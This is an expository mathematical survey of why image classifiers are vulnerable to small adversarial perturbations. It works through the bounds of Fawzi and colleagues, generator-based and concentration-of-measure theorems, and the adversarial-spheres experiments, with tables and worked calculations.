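In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 4s from 5s and, as a separate task, photographs of airplanes from photographs of automobiles. They shifted each digit by up to 3 pixels in each direction and scaled every image to length 1. Each task had 1,000 test images, with 2,000 training images for the digits and 1,000 for the photographs. They trained linear, quadratic and cubic machines, and two with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which score an image with a sum of bumps centred on training images. Narrower bumps allow a more intricate boundary.

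| Classifier | Digits: training error | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: training error | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.8% | 7.0% | 0.08 | 14.5% | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 0% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 4.2% | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 0% | 1.1% | 0.16 | 7.6% | 16.0% | 0.04 |
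| RBF, narrow | 0% | 0.5% | 0.32 | 0% | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the quadratic machine was more than twice as robust as the linear one, and the narrow RBF machine's robustness was almost half the average distance between classes. On the photographs, the nonlinear machines made fewer errors but gained little or no robustness, and the quadratic machine's measured robustness was slightly lower than the linear one's. The quadratic machine also withstood less random noise, with perturbations of length 0.73 compared with 0.94 for the linear machine.

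The figures for nonlinear machines may be too high, because the numerical search behind them gives only an upper bound on each minimal perturbation. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that results against one attack usually guarantee nothing against others. A better search could therefore shrink the improvement on digits, and it could lower the quadratic machine's 0.03 on photographs but not raise it.

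Alexandr and colleagues compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary for some polynomial classifiers. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it, which gives a system of polynomial equations. They compute all the isolated solutions, including complex ones, and keep the real solution closest to the input. For typical networks with one hidden layer and squared inputs, they prove that the number of solutions is twice the number of input coordinates or hidden units, whichever is smaller. A 28 × 28 image therefore gives at most 1,568 solutions. With higher powers, the number can grow exponentially.

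### The bounds on these data

Fawzi and colleagues report the distinguishability terms for both tasks but don't add the risk terms. The table below adds them, using the training errors, $M = 1$ and equally common classes. It uses the general linear bound, which allows an intercept, and follows their choice of $K = 1$ for the quadratic bound.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear machine, measured | 0.08 | 0.04 |
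| Linear bound without the risk term | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Linear bound with the risk term | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Quadratic machine, measured | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Quadratic bound without the risk term | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Quadratic bound with the risk term | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| The same without the factor 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Without the risk term, the linear bound is close to the measured robustness, but it then applies only to linear classifiers that make no errors, and these machines make many. With the risk term, the bound is four times the measured robustness on the digits and sixteen times on the photographs. Most of the bound then comes from the risk term, because the proof treats every mislabelled image as if it were as far from the boundary as possible. For the photographs, the bound exceeds the distance between the classes. The linear theorem therefore doesn't explain why these machines are fragile, although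 the closeness of the class means may still be part of the reason.

The quadratic bound with its factor 2 is vacuous on both tasks. Since $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ is zero at the origin, an adversary can always reach the boundary by turning the image black, which takes a perturbation of length 1. When $K = 1$, some boundary point always lies within 45 degrees of the image's direction, so no unit-length image is more than 0.71 from the boundary. Dropping the factor 2 lowers the bound for digits to 0.70, which is almost the same. For the photographs it gives 0.52, which is tighter but still above the class distance of 0.39. A larger $K$ would weaken all of these figures. They also apply only if the trained machine has no offset or linear terms, but Fawzi and colleagues specify only the degree of their polynomial kernels.

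### Is low flexibility the cause of fragility?

Fawzi and colleagues propose, as a general explanation, that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes this explanation as not entirely separate from the common belief at the time that networks were fragile because they were highly nonlinear. Goodfellow's group had instead blamed behaviour that was too linear, which is closer to the explanation from Fawzi and colleagues.

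The theoretical part of the argument compares two upper bounds on robustness. The quadratic bound is usually much higher than the linear one, so it rules out less, but it doesn't show that a more robust classifier exists. In the 2015 preprint, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that the larger distinguishability suggests adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. In the journal version, they wrote instead that it suggests robust classifiers exist in flexible families, and added that the result doesn't show that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

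The line images give much better support, because Fawzi and colleagues exhibit a quadratic classifier that is both accurate and robust on them. Low flexibility is therefore what makes linear classifiers fragile on that task. The digits are also consistent with this explanation, although the wide RBF machine was less robust than the quadratic one. The photographs are harder to reconcile with it, because the quadratic machine was no more robust than the linear one, even though the quadratic bound without the risk term is more than ten times the linear bound.

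Fawzi and colleagues say that the photographs may need a still more flexible family of classifiers or better training, and they take the gap between 0.03 and the theoretical bound as a sign that quadratic classifiers can be improved. Better training may well help, but the gap is weak evidence that it would. On the 2 × 2 line images, the bound is three times the most that any accurate classifier can achieve, so a classifier can be close to the best possible and still fall far below the bound.

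Their experiments with convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across the image, also gave mixed results. On a ten-class photograph task, they compared networks with one, two and three hidden layers, stopping training early where necessary so that all had about 35% error. Robustness rose clearly from one layer to two but only marginally from two to three. Adding more filters to a one-layer network made almost no difference, although this also makes a network more flexible. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, changed their labels after perturbations averaging only 0.3% of the image's length. The survey also describes an experiment by Pedro Tabacof and a colleague, who concluded that a weak, shallow and more linear classifier was as susceptible as a strong deep one. Too little flexibility in a family of classifiers can make robustness impossible, as it does for the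 line images, but these networks were fragile even though they had more than enough flexibility.

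## What limits every classifier when the data come from a smooth generator?

The bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers don't apply to deep networks, because their proofs need a score of a particular form. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues replace this requirement with an assumption about the data, that a smooth function generates every image from a Gaussian random vector. Their bound holds for any classifier and depends only on how often the classifier gives each label and how much the function stretches distances.

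### Images made from random vectors

A generator $g$ turns a list of $d$ random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. The numbers are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the space of all such lists is called the latent space. In generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders, $g$ is a neural network trained to produce images that resemble real ones. The latent vector often has about 100 numbers while the image has thousands of pixel values, so the generated images occupy only a low-dimensional part of image space.

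An adversary may or may not be restricted to images the generator can produce. The in-distribution robustness $r_{\text{in}}(x)$ of a generated image $x$ is the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. The unconstrained robustness $r_{\text{unc}}(x)$ is the size of the ordinary minimal perturbation, which may lead to any image. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generator whose outputs lie on a circle of radius 1. Suppose a classifier splits the plane along the horizontal line through the centre. From the top of the circle, the shortest path to the line goes straight down to the centre and has length 1. An adversary who must land on the circle has to go to its far left or far right, at distance $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Unconstrained robustness never exceeds in-distribution robustness, so an upper bound on in-distribution robustness also applies to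 unconstrained robustness.

The smoothness assumption is that $g$ has a modulus of continuity, an increasing function $\omega$ with

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z - z'\|)$$

for all latent vectors $z$ and $z'$. For a generator with Lipschitz constant $L$, $\omega(t) = Lt$, so a step of length $t$ in latent space moves the image by at most $Lt$. The definition also permits $\omega(0) > 0$, which lets the generator jump between separate clusters of images. The theorem then gives no information about perturbations shorter than the jump.

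### The theorem and its proof

The proof rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell and, independently, Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take any set $A$ of latent vectors, write its probability as $\Phi(a)$, and enlarge it by adding every point within distance $t$. The enlarged set $A_t$ satisfies

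$$P(A_t) \ge \Phi(a + t).$$

A half-space attains equality. The half-space of vectors whose first coordinate is at most $a$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, and enlarging it by $t$ moves its edge to $a + t$. Any other set with the same starting probability grows at least as much. In 100 dimensions, enlarging a half-space by 1 raises its probability from 50% to 84%, while enlarging a ball around the origin by 1 raises its probability from 50% to about 92%.

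The theorem follows in four steps.

1. A classifier that labels images also labels latent vectors, since each vector has an image. Let $B_i$ be the set of latent vectors whose images receive label $i$, and $p_i$ its probability, which is the share of generated images with that label.
2. The complement of $B_i$ has probability $1 - p_i$, which we write as $\Phi(a_i)$. By the isoperimetric inequality, enlarging the complement by $t$ gives a set of probability at least $\Phi(a_i + t)$. The added points have label $i$ and lie within $t$ of a different label, and their probability is at least $\Phi(a_i + t) - \Phi(a_i)$.
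3. No latent vector has two labels, so these probabilities add up over the labels.
4. A latent step of length $t$ changes the image by at most $\omega(t)$. To cover image perturbations of size $\eta$, set $t = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$.

The result is

$$P\bigl(r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta\bigr) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(\Phi\bigl(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\bigr) - \Phi(a_i)\Bigr),$$

where $K$ is the number of labels.

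Step 2 removes the bound's dependence on the classifier's form, because the isoperimetric inequality holds for every set, however complicated its boundary. The bound then depends only on the label shares and the generator. The proof doesn't use the true labels, so the theorem also covers a perfect classifier and people sorting the images. A perturbation that really turns a 3 into an 8 also counts as a change of label. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands all small perturbations, then no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

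### Two classes, ten classes and a thousand

With ten equally common labels, each complement has probability 0.9, so $a_i = 1.282$. To find the distance within which a quarter of the latent points must lie near another label, solve

$$10\,\bigl(\Phi(1.282 + t) - 0.9\bigr) = 0.25.$$

This gives $\Phi(1.282 + t) = 0.925$, so $1.282 + t = 1.440$ and $t = 0.158$. A latent vector with 100 coordinates has an average length of 9.97, so the normalised distance is 0.016, which is the value in the tables of Fawzi and colleagues. For two equally common labels, $a_i = 0$ and the equation becomes $2(\Phi(t) - 0.5) = 0.25$, which gives $t = 0.319$, or 0.032 after normalisation.

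| Equally common labels | A quarter of points within | Half of points within | Average distance at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.674 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.277 |

The bound on distance to the boundary falls slowly as the number of labels grows, because more labels mean more boundaries. It rises when the labels cover unequal shares of the data. If one of two labels covers 99% of the data, the theorem implies that a quarter of the points lie within 1.65 of the boundary, compared with 0.319 for equal shares.

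None of these distances depends on $d$, but a typical latent vector has length close to $\sqrt d$, so they become a smaller fraction of that length as $d$ grows. A distance of 0.158 is about 0.016 of the length when $d = 100$ and 0.0016 when $d = 10{,}000$. For images, the distance becomes $0.158L$. If we scale the generator so that images have the same average length as latent vectors, this is a small fraction of a typical image's length when $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. High dimension therefore produces fragility only if the generator stays smooth as the dimension grows.

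Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound on the share of fragile points, $1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-t^2/2}$ with $t = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$, which holds when no label covers more than half of the data. It is convenient for large distances. At $t = 2$ it gives 83%, while the full formula for two equal classes gives 95%. Below $t = 0.67$ the simpler bound is negative and therefore uninformative, so none of the figures for a quarter of the points could have come from it.

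### Which classifiers attain the bound

With two labels, a classifier attains the latent-space bound if its boundary is flat in latent space, because both decision regions are then half-spaces. The same boundary may be curved in image space. For example, a generator that maps $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(z_1, z_2 + \sin z_1)$ turns the flat boundary $z_2 = 0$ into a sine curve. The classifier also attains the image-space bound only if the generator stretches distances across the boundary by the full amount that $\omega$ allows.

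Other boundaries can be much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues divide latent space into unit cubes and assign two labels in a checkerboard pattern, with each label covering half of the probability. They prove that at least a share $1 - (1 - t)^d$ of the points lies within $t$ of the other label. For $d = 100$ and $t = 0.01$ that is 63%, while the theorem guarantees only 0.8%.

No classifier with three or more labels can attain the bound. Equality would require the complement of every region to be a half-space, so every region would also be a half-space, and three or more half-spaces can't partition a space. Fawzi and colleagues write that equality holds whenever the regions are linearly separable in latent space, but this is true only for two labels.

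The best arrangement at small distances follows from a theorem in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* (Milman and Neeman, 2018), which shows how to divide Gaussian space into $q$ regions of given probabilities with the least total boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density at each point. When the space has at least $q - 1$ dimensions, the unique solution is a simplicial cluster. For equal probabilities, this cluster is defined by $q$ points at equal distances from one another and from the origin, and each region contains the latent vectors closest to one of these points. Three such regions meet in a Y shape with angles of 120 degrees.

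For small $t$, the share of points within $t$ of the boundary is about $2t$ times the total weighted boundary. With three equal classes, this share is $1.20t$ for the simplicial cluster and $1.09t$ in the bound of Fawzi and colleagues. With ten, the figures are $2.18t$ and $1.76t$, so the bound is about a fifth below the smallest share any classifier can achieve. The simplicial cluster may no longer be optimal at larger distances, since the theorem concerns only the boundary itself. For ten equal classes, a quarter of the points lie within about 0.13 of the cluster's boundary, not far below the bound of 0.158.

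Trained generators may tend towards this arrangement. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a continuous generator can't jump between classes, so it must turn latent vectors near a border into images that belong to neither class. A good generator keeps this border zone small, and step 2 of the proof measures the same zone. In the paper's experiments, the better GANs had latent classes closer to simplicial clusters. On data from such a generator, an accurate classifier should come close to the best possible robustness in latent space.

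### Perturbations outside the generator's range

An unconstrained adversary has more options than an in-distribution one, but Fawzi and colleagues show that no bound on unconstrained robustness for all classifiers can be lower than the in-distribution bound by more than a factor of two. Given a classifier $f$, they define a classifier $\tilde f$ that replaces each input with the nearest generated image and returns the label $f$ gives that image. The two classifiers agree on generated images, so they have the same risk and the same in-distribution robustness.

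Now take a generated image $x$ and any input $x'$ that $\tilde f$ labels differently. Let $y$ be the generated image nearest to $x'$. It is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|x - y\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|x' - y\| \le 2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

But $y$ is a generated image with a different label from $x$, so $\|x - y\|$ is at least $r_{\text{in}}(x)$. Every label-changing perturbation of $x$ therefore has length at least $r_{\text{in}}(x)/2$.

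This argument works because the family contains all classifiers. If $f$ is linear, $\tilde f$ generally isn't, so the result doesn't carry over to the linear family. Finding the nearest generated image is also a hard optimisation problem. Some later defences clean an input with a diffusion model, a generator that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. They resemble $\tilde f$ but may not work the way it does in the proof. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports evidence against the explanation that such cleaning helps by moving attacked images closer to the originals.

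### Shared perturbations and imperfect generators

A similar proof gives perturbations that change the output of two classifiers at once, which may help to explain why attacks on one network often work on another. Suppose that $f$ and $h$ disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the generated images. For each label $i$, start from the latent vectors to which neither classifier gives that label, and enlarge this set by $t$. From any added point that both classifiers label $i$, a step of at most $t$ leads to a point that neither labels $i$, so one perturbation changes both labels. Vectors on which the classifiers already disagree cost at most $2\delta$. If no label of $f$ covers more than a share $\tfrac12 - \delta$ of the data, the share of images with a common perturbation of size at most $\omega(t)$ is at least

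$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-t^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

Two classifiers that each mislabel at most 2.5% of the data disagree on at most 5% of it. For $t = 2$, at least 73% of the images then have a common perturbation. The theorem shows only that these perturbations exist. An adversary who knows only one of the classifiers may find a different perturbation that doesn't change the other classifier's label.

Real images don't come exactly from a generator, so Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for approximate generators. They measure the generator's error by the Wasserstein distance $\delta$, the smallest average distance the generated images must move for their distribution to match the real one. An adversary can first move a real image to its generated partner, which is an average distance of $\delta$ away. If the label hasn't changed, the adversary then applies the smallest perturbation that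 changes the partner's label. When $\omega$ is concave, the average unconstrained robustness on real images is therefore at most $\omega(m) + \delta$, where $m$ is the bound on the average latent distance. For ten equal classes and a Lipschitz generator, this is $0.473L + \delta$. The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small compared with the distances between classes, and a generator can produce convincing images without being that close to the real distribution pixel by pixel.

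*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the approach to other distributions that satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, as the Gaussian does.

### The 2018 experiments

Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 latent coordinates on two sets of small colour photographs, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles). They then measured how far they had to perturb images to change the labels that several networks assigned. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, divided by the average length of a latent vector or of an image.

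| Data and classifier | Error rate | Latent space | In distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN: two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN: ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
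| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the robustness of the best SVHN network is about 40% of the bound, and that of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is a little over 20%. In image space, the bound is about eleven times the best in-distribution robustness on SVHN and about twelve times the best on CIFAR-10. The measured values come from a numerical search, so the real gaps may be wider.

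The ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness varies widely between networks. For ResNet-101 it is close to the factor of two in the theorem about $\tilde f$, while for the ordinary Wide ResNet it is about 30. If the measured in-distribution value is accurate, replacing each input with the nearest generated image would raise the Wide ResNet's unconstrained robustness from 0.0002 to at least about 0.003. That would still be far below the bound of 0.10.

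A bound of 0.36 or 0.10 also allows quite large perturbations. It guarantees that a quarter of the images can be made to change label by a perturbation of at most about a third or a tenth of their own length. The networks changed labels after much smaller perturbations, which the theorem doesn't explain.

### Why the image-space bound is loose

On SVHN, the bound exceeds the measured value for ResNet-101 by a factor of about 2.4 in latent space and about 12 in image space. Converting latent distance to image distance therefore loosens the bound by a factor of nearly 5 here, and by just under 3 on CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained network. Fawzi and colleagues suspected that the smoothness assumption was too conservative.

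The modulus $\omega$ measures the generator's greatest stretch in any direction, but the nearest decision boundary may lie in a direction that the generator hardly stretches. For example, the generator that maps $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(z_1, 10z_2)$ has Lipschitz constant 10. With two equal classes, the theorem guarantees that a quarter of the images lie within 3.19 of the boundary. This distance is exact for a classifier that uses the sign of the second coordinate. If the task requires the sign of the first coordinate, the correct distance is 0.319, but the theorem can't give a lower figure than 3.19 because it must hold for both classifiers.

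Well-separated classes make the problem worse. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, apply the same isoperimetric inequality to the generator. They show that a generator whose output has little probability between its clusters must have a large Lipschitz constant. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $D$ apart,

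$$L \ge \sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

If $D = 6\sigma$, then $L$ is at least $90\sigma$, and the bound for a quarter of the points is at least $28.7\sigma$. For a flat boundary halfway between the clusters, a quarter of the points lie within $2.3\sigma$ of the boundary, so the bound is more than twelve times the actual distance. This discrepancy grows very quickly with the distance between the clusters.

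To reduce the effect of extreme stretching, Fawzi and colleagues replaced the strict modulus with one that may fail for a small share of latent vectors. With ten equal classes, for example, 31% of the points lie within latent distance 0.2 of another label. Ignoring the 6% of latent vectors around which the generator stretches most still leaves a guarantee for 25% of the points. They estimated the remaining stretch by gradient ascent from 100 random latent vectors. This search can miss the greatest stretch, so the figures of 0.36 and 0.10 are estimates of the bound, and the true values may be higher.

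*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan, 2021) gives a method for computing guaranteed upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of generators, including DCGANs trained on CIFAR-10. Combined with the theorem, such a limit would give a proved bound for the generated images, though the bound would still reflect the worst direction.

### Later generators

In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid the large Lipschitz constant by using generators that take the class as an extra input. Each class then has its own map from latent space, and that map doesn't have to stretch across the gaps between classes. An adversary can no longer reach another class by moving through latent space, so their bound starts from the errors a classifier already makes. With images from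 BigGAN, a much stronger generator than DCGAN, they estimated that a classifier with at least 15% risk has a robust accuracy of at most 81.8% against perturbations of length 2. The best network they trained reached 49.1%.

They also attacked these networks using only generated images. Robust accuracy was then much higher and closer to the bound, so most of the successful perturbations take images outside the generator's range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to real image distributions. The bound is too high to establish inevitability, but a high upper bound doesn't show that a classifier with 80% robust accuracy exists. Their in-distribution results are better evidence, since a classifier that made the same errors on generated images and none elsewhere would be as robust to all perturbations as these networks are to generated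 ones. Still, the attack may have missed some errors, and building such a classifier would require knowing the true label of every other input.

Zhang and colleagues report that the 2018 bound was vacuous for an ordinary GAN trained on handwritten digits, with an estimated Lipschitz constant of 27 and perturbations shorter than 3. This is true of the simplified formula, but with the same constant and ten equal classes, the full formula guarantees that about 18% of the images change label within a distance of 3. That figure also depends on their estimate of the constant, which is probably too low because they sampled random nearby latent vectors, and these rarely lie in the direction of greatest stretch.

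No one seems to have published a recalculation of the 2018 bound with the generators of 2025 or 2026. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested related assumptions on real photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They compared the same photographs at several resolutions and found that each class occupies a rapidly shrinking share of the volume of image space as the resolution rises. This conflicts with theorems that assume each class is spread over that space, but not with the generator theorem, which requires a smooth generator and allows the images to have no volume at all.

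The networks in the 2018 comparison are dated as well. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that synthetic images and learned features from diffusion models both make adversarially trained classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10 and other data sets.

Repeating the calculation with a diffusion model would not necessarily give a tighter bound. Salmona and colleagues point out that the latent vector of such a model includes the noise added at every step, so it has many times more coordinates than the image. In their experiments, diffusion models reproduced separate clusters even though the network applied at each step had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. But the theorem uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain of steps, which must still be large when the classes are well separated, because the isoperimetric inequality applies to the chain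 as it does to any other generator.

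## Must every classifier that makes some errors be fragile in high dimensions?

The generator theorem uses the labels a classifier gives and ignores whether they are right. Another group of theorems starts from the classifier's mistakes. These theorems assume that the data concentrate, meaning that almost all inputs lie near any set of moderate probability. If the set of mistakes has moderate probability, then almost all inputs lie near a mistake, whatever the set's shape. These theorems mostly use the error-region definition of a successful attack.

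### How a small error region reaches most inputs

Let α be the probability of the error region, which is the classifier's risk. The adversarial risk at budget ε is the probability of the same region after enlarging it by ε. For standard Gaussian data, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

$$\text{adversarial risk} \ge \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \varepsilon\bigr).$$

In 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a 32 × 32 colour photograph, a typical input has length $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, and two random inputs lie about 78 apart. For a risk of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, so a budget of 2.33 is enough to turn at least half of all inputs into errors. A budget of 4.65 is enough for at least 99%.

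The classifier that does best against this adversary makes all its errors in a half-space, for example wherever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Most inputs have a first coordinate between −2 and 2, so changing that one coordinate by a few units is enough to cause an error. Classifiers with other error regions do worse. For example, if a classifier errs on the longest 1% of inputs, half of the data lies within a distance of about 1.65 of an error, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all inputs have almost the same length.

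Reducing the risk helps, but slowly:

| Risk | Half of inputs lie within | As a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.6% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion, a factor of ten million, multiplies the distance by only 2.6.

### Two concentric spheres

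Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using data they could analyse exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one.

Their theorem holds for any classifier. Among all error regions of a given probability on a sphere, a cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, has the greatest average distance from the other points. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. With risk α on the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about

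$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a risk of 1% in 500 dimensions this is 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. So in 500 dimensions, a network can pass a very large random test and still have an error near almost every input. Below 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors in the fully trained networks.

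Gilmer and colleagues also compared 60 networks with the theoretical optimum, using three architectures and five sizes of training set. When a network made enough errors for its risk to be estimated from a million samples, its average distance to an error was close to the largest possible for that risk. It is less clear how close the most accurate networks come to the optimum. They made no errors in 10 million draws, so their risk on the inner sphere is very probably below 3 in 10 million. At that risk, the formula gives a maximum average distance of at least 0.22. The measured distance of 0.18 is about four fifths of that, and the true distance may be smaller because the search may have missed closer errors.

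One of the architectures was a quadratic network, with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs and an output with an offset. After a rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the ellipsoid

$$a_1z_1^2 + \dots + a_{500}z_{500}^2 = 1.$$

The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient $a_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. A coefficient above 1 leaves part of the inner sphere outside the ellipsoid, and one below 0.59 leaves part of the outer sphere inside it.

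Trained on 50 million points, the quadratic network was perfect. Trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. (The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated risk of $10^{-20}$, while a figure caption gives 394 and $10^{-11}$.)

A made-up example shows how a network can be so accurate with wrong coefficients. Let 250 coefficients be 0.4 and the other 250 be 1.2, so all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere, the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the left-hand side of the equation is a weighted average of the coefficients. At a typical point, each group has about half of the weight. The left-hand side is then near 0.8 on the inner sphere and near 1.35 on the outer one, and the network labels both points correctly. It mislabels an inner point only if the first group has less than a quarter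 of the weight, which happens about once in $10^{17}$ draws. An adversary can cause this error by moving a typical inner point 0.26 along the sphere.

### Beyond the sphere

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that the argument works without an isoperimetric inequality. They need only a distance $b$ such that enlarging any set of probability at least one half by $b$ covers more than 1 − α of the probability. Suppose the error region has probability at least α, and at least half of the inputs lie farther than $b$ from it. Enlarging that half by $b$ would cover so much of the probability that it would have to overlap the error region, a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Enlarging this set by another $b$ shows that nearly all inputs lie within $2b$ of an error.

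This proof covers many more kinds of data, but its constants are weaker. For example, suppose each input is a list of 10,000 independent coordinates, and distance is the number of coordinates changed. Whatever the coordinates' distributions, a standard concentration inequality (McDiarmid's) shows that the average distance to a 1% error region is at most 152 changes. For fair random bits, the exact maximum of this average is about 117.

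Data with well-separated classes don't concentrate as a whole. If two clusters are far apart, one of them already has probability one half, and enlarging it slightly doesn't reach the other. Elvis Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* avoids this difficulty by making its assumption for each class separately. If a class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality with scale σ, and the classifier mislabels a share α of it, then the share of the class farther than ε from an error is at most

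$$\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(\varepsilon - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

once ε exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}$. For a standard Gaussian class and a 1% error rate, half of the class lies within 4.2 of an error by this formula, compared with 2.33 by the isoperimetric inequality. A wide gap between the classes gives no protection here, because the errors spread within a class.

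All these theorems exempt a perfect classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved one that doesn't. They assume that each class has a bounded density on the sphere or on the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density of that class relative to the uniform distribution. Then the share of the class that the classifier mislabels, or that an adversary can move to another label within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

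$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The proof treats everything outside the region with the correct label as the set to enlarge, so it needs no mistakes.

If a class is spread evenly over half of a 3,072-dimensional cube, $U$ is 2, and at ε = 1 the theorem covers more than 99.9% of the class. This is a severe limit, because the cube's diagonal is 55 long. But the limit depends heavily on $U$. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 1/2, $U$ is $2^{3072}$, and the bound gives no information until ε reaches 18.4, even though two random members of the class are only about 11 apart. Photographs probably fill an even smaller part of the full cube, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the bound gives little information about them.

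Limiting how much each pixel can change, instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, also weakens the bound. Experiments with photographs often use this per-pixel (ℓ∞) measure with a limit of 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Even if ten classes filled the cube evenly, a sharper version of the theorem would cover only 13% of a class at this limit. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of fragility is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions.

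### Zero error, or data that do not concentrate

Theorems that start from an error region don't apply to a classifier without errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ lie about $r\sqrt2$ apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses these distances to derive a feature that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under perturbations of up to an eighth of the gap between them.

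Ordinary training doesn't reliably lead to zero error. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network from perfect coefficients and trained it further. Its average loss on test data fell, but within 1,000 steps it had developed errors that an adversary could find, because training minimizes the average loss, which errors this rare hardly affect. Even a perfect classifier gives limited protection if the adversary may leave the spheres. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the average distance to the boundary is at most 0.15.

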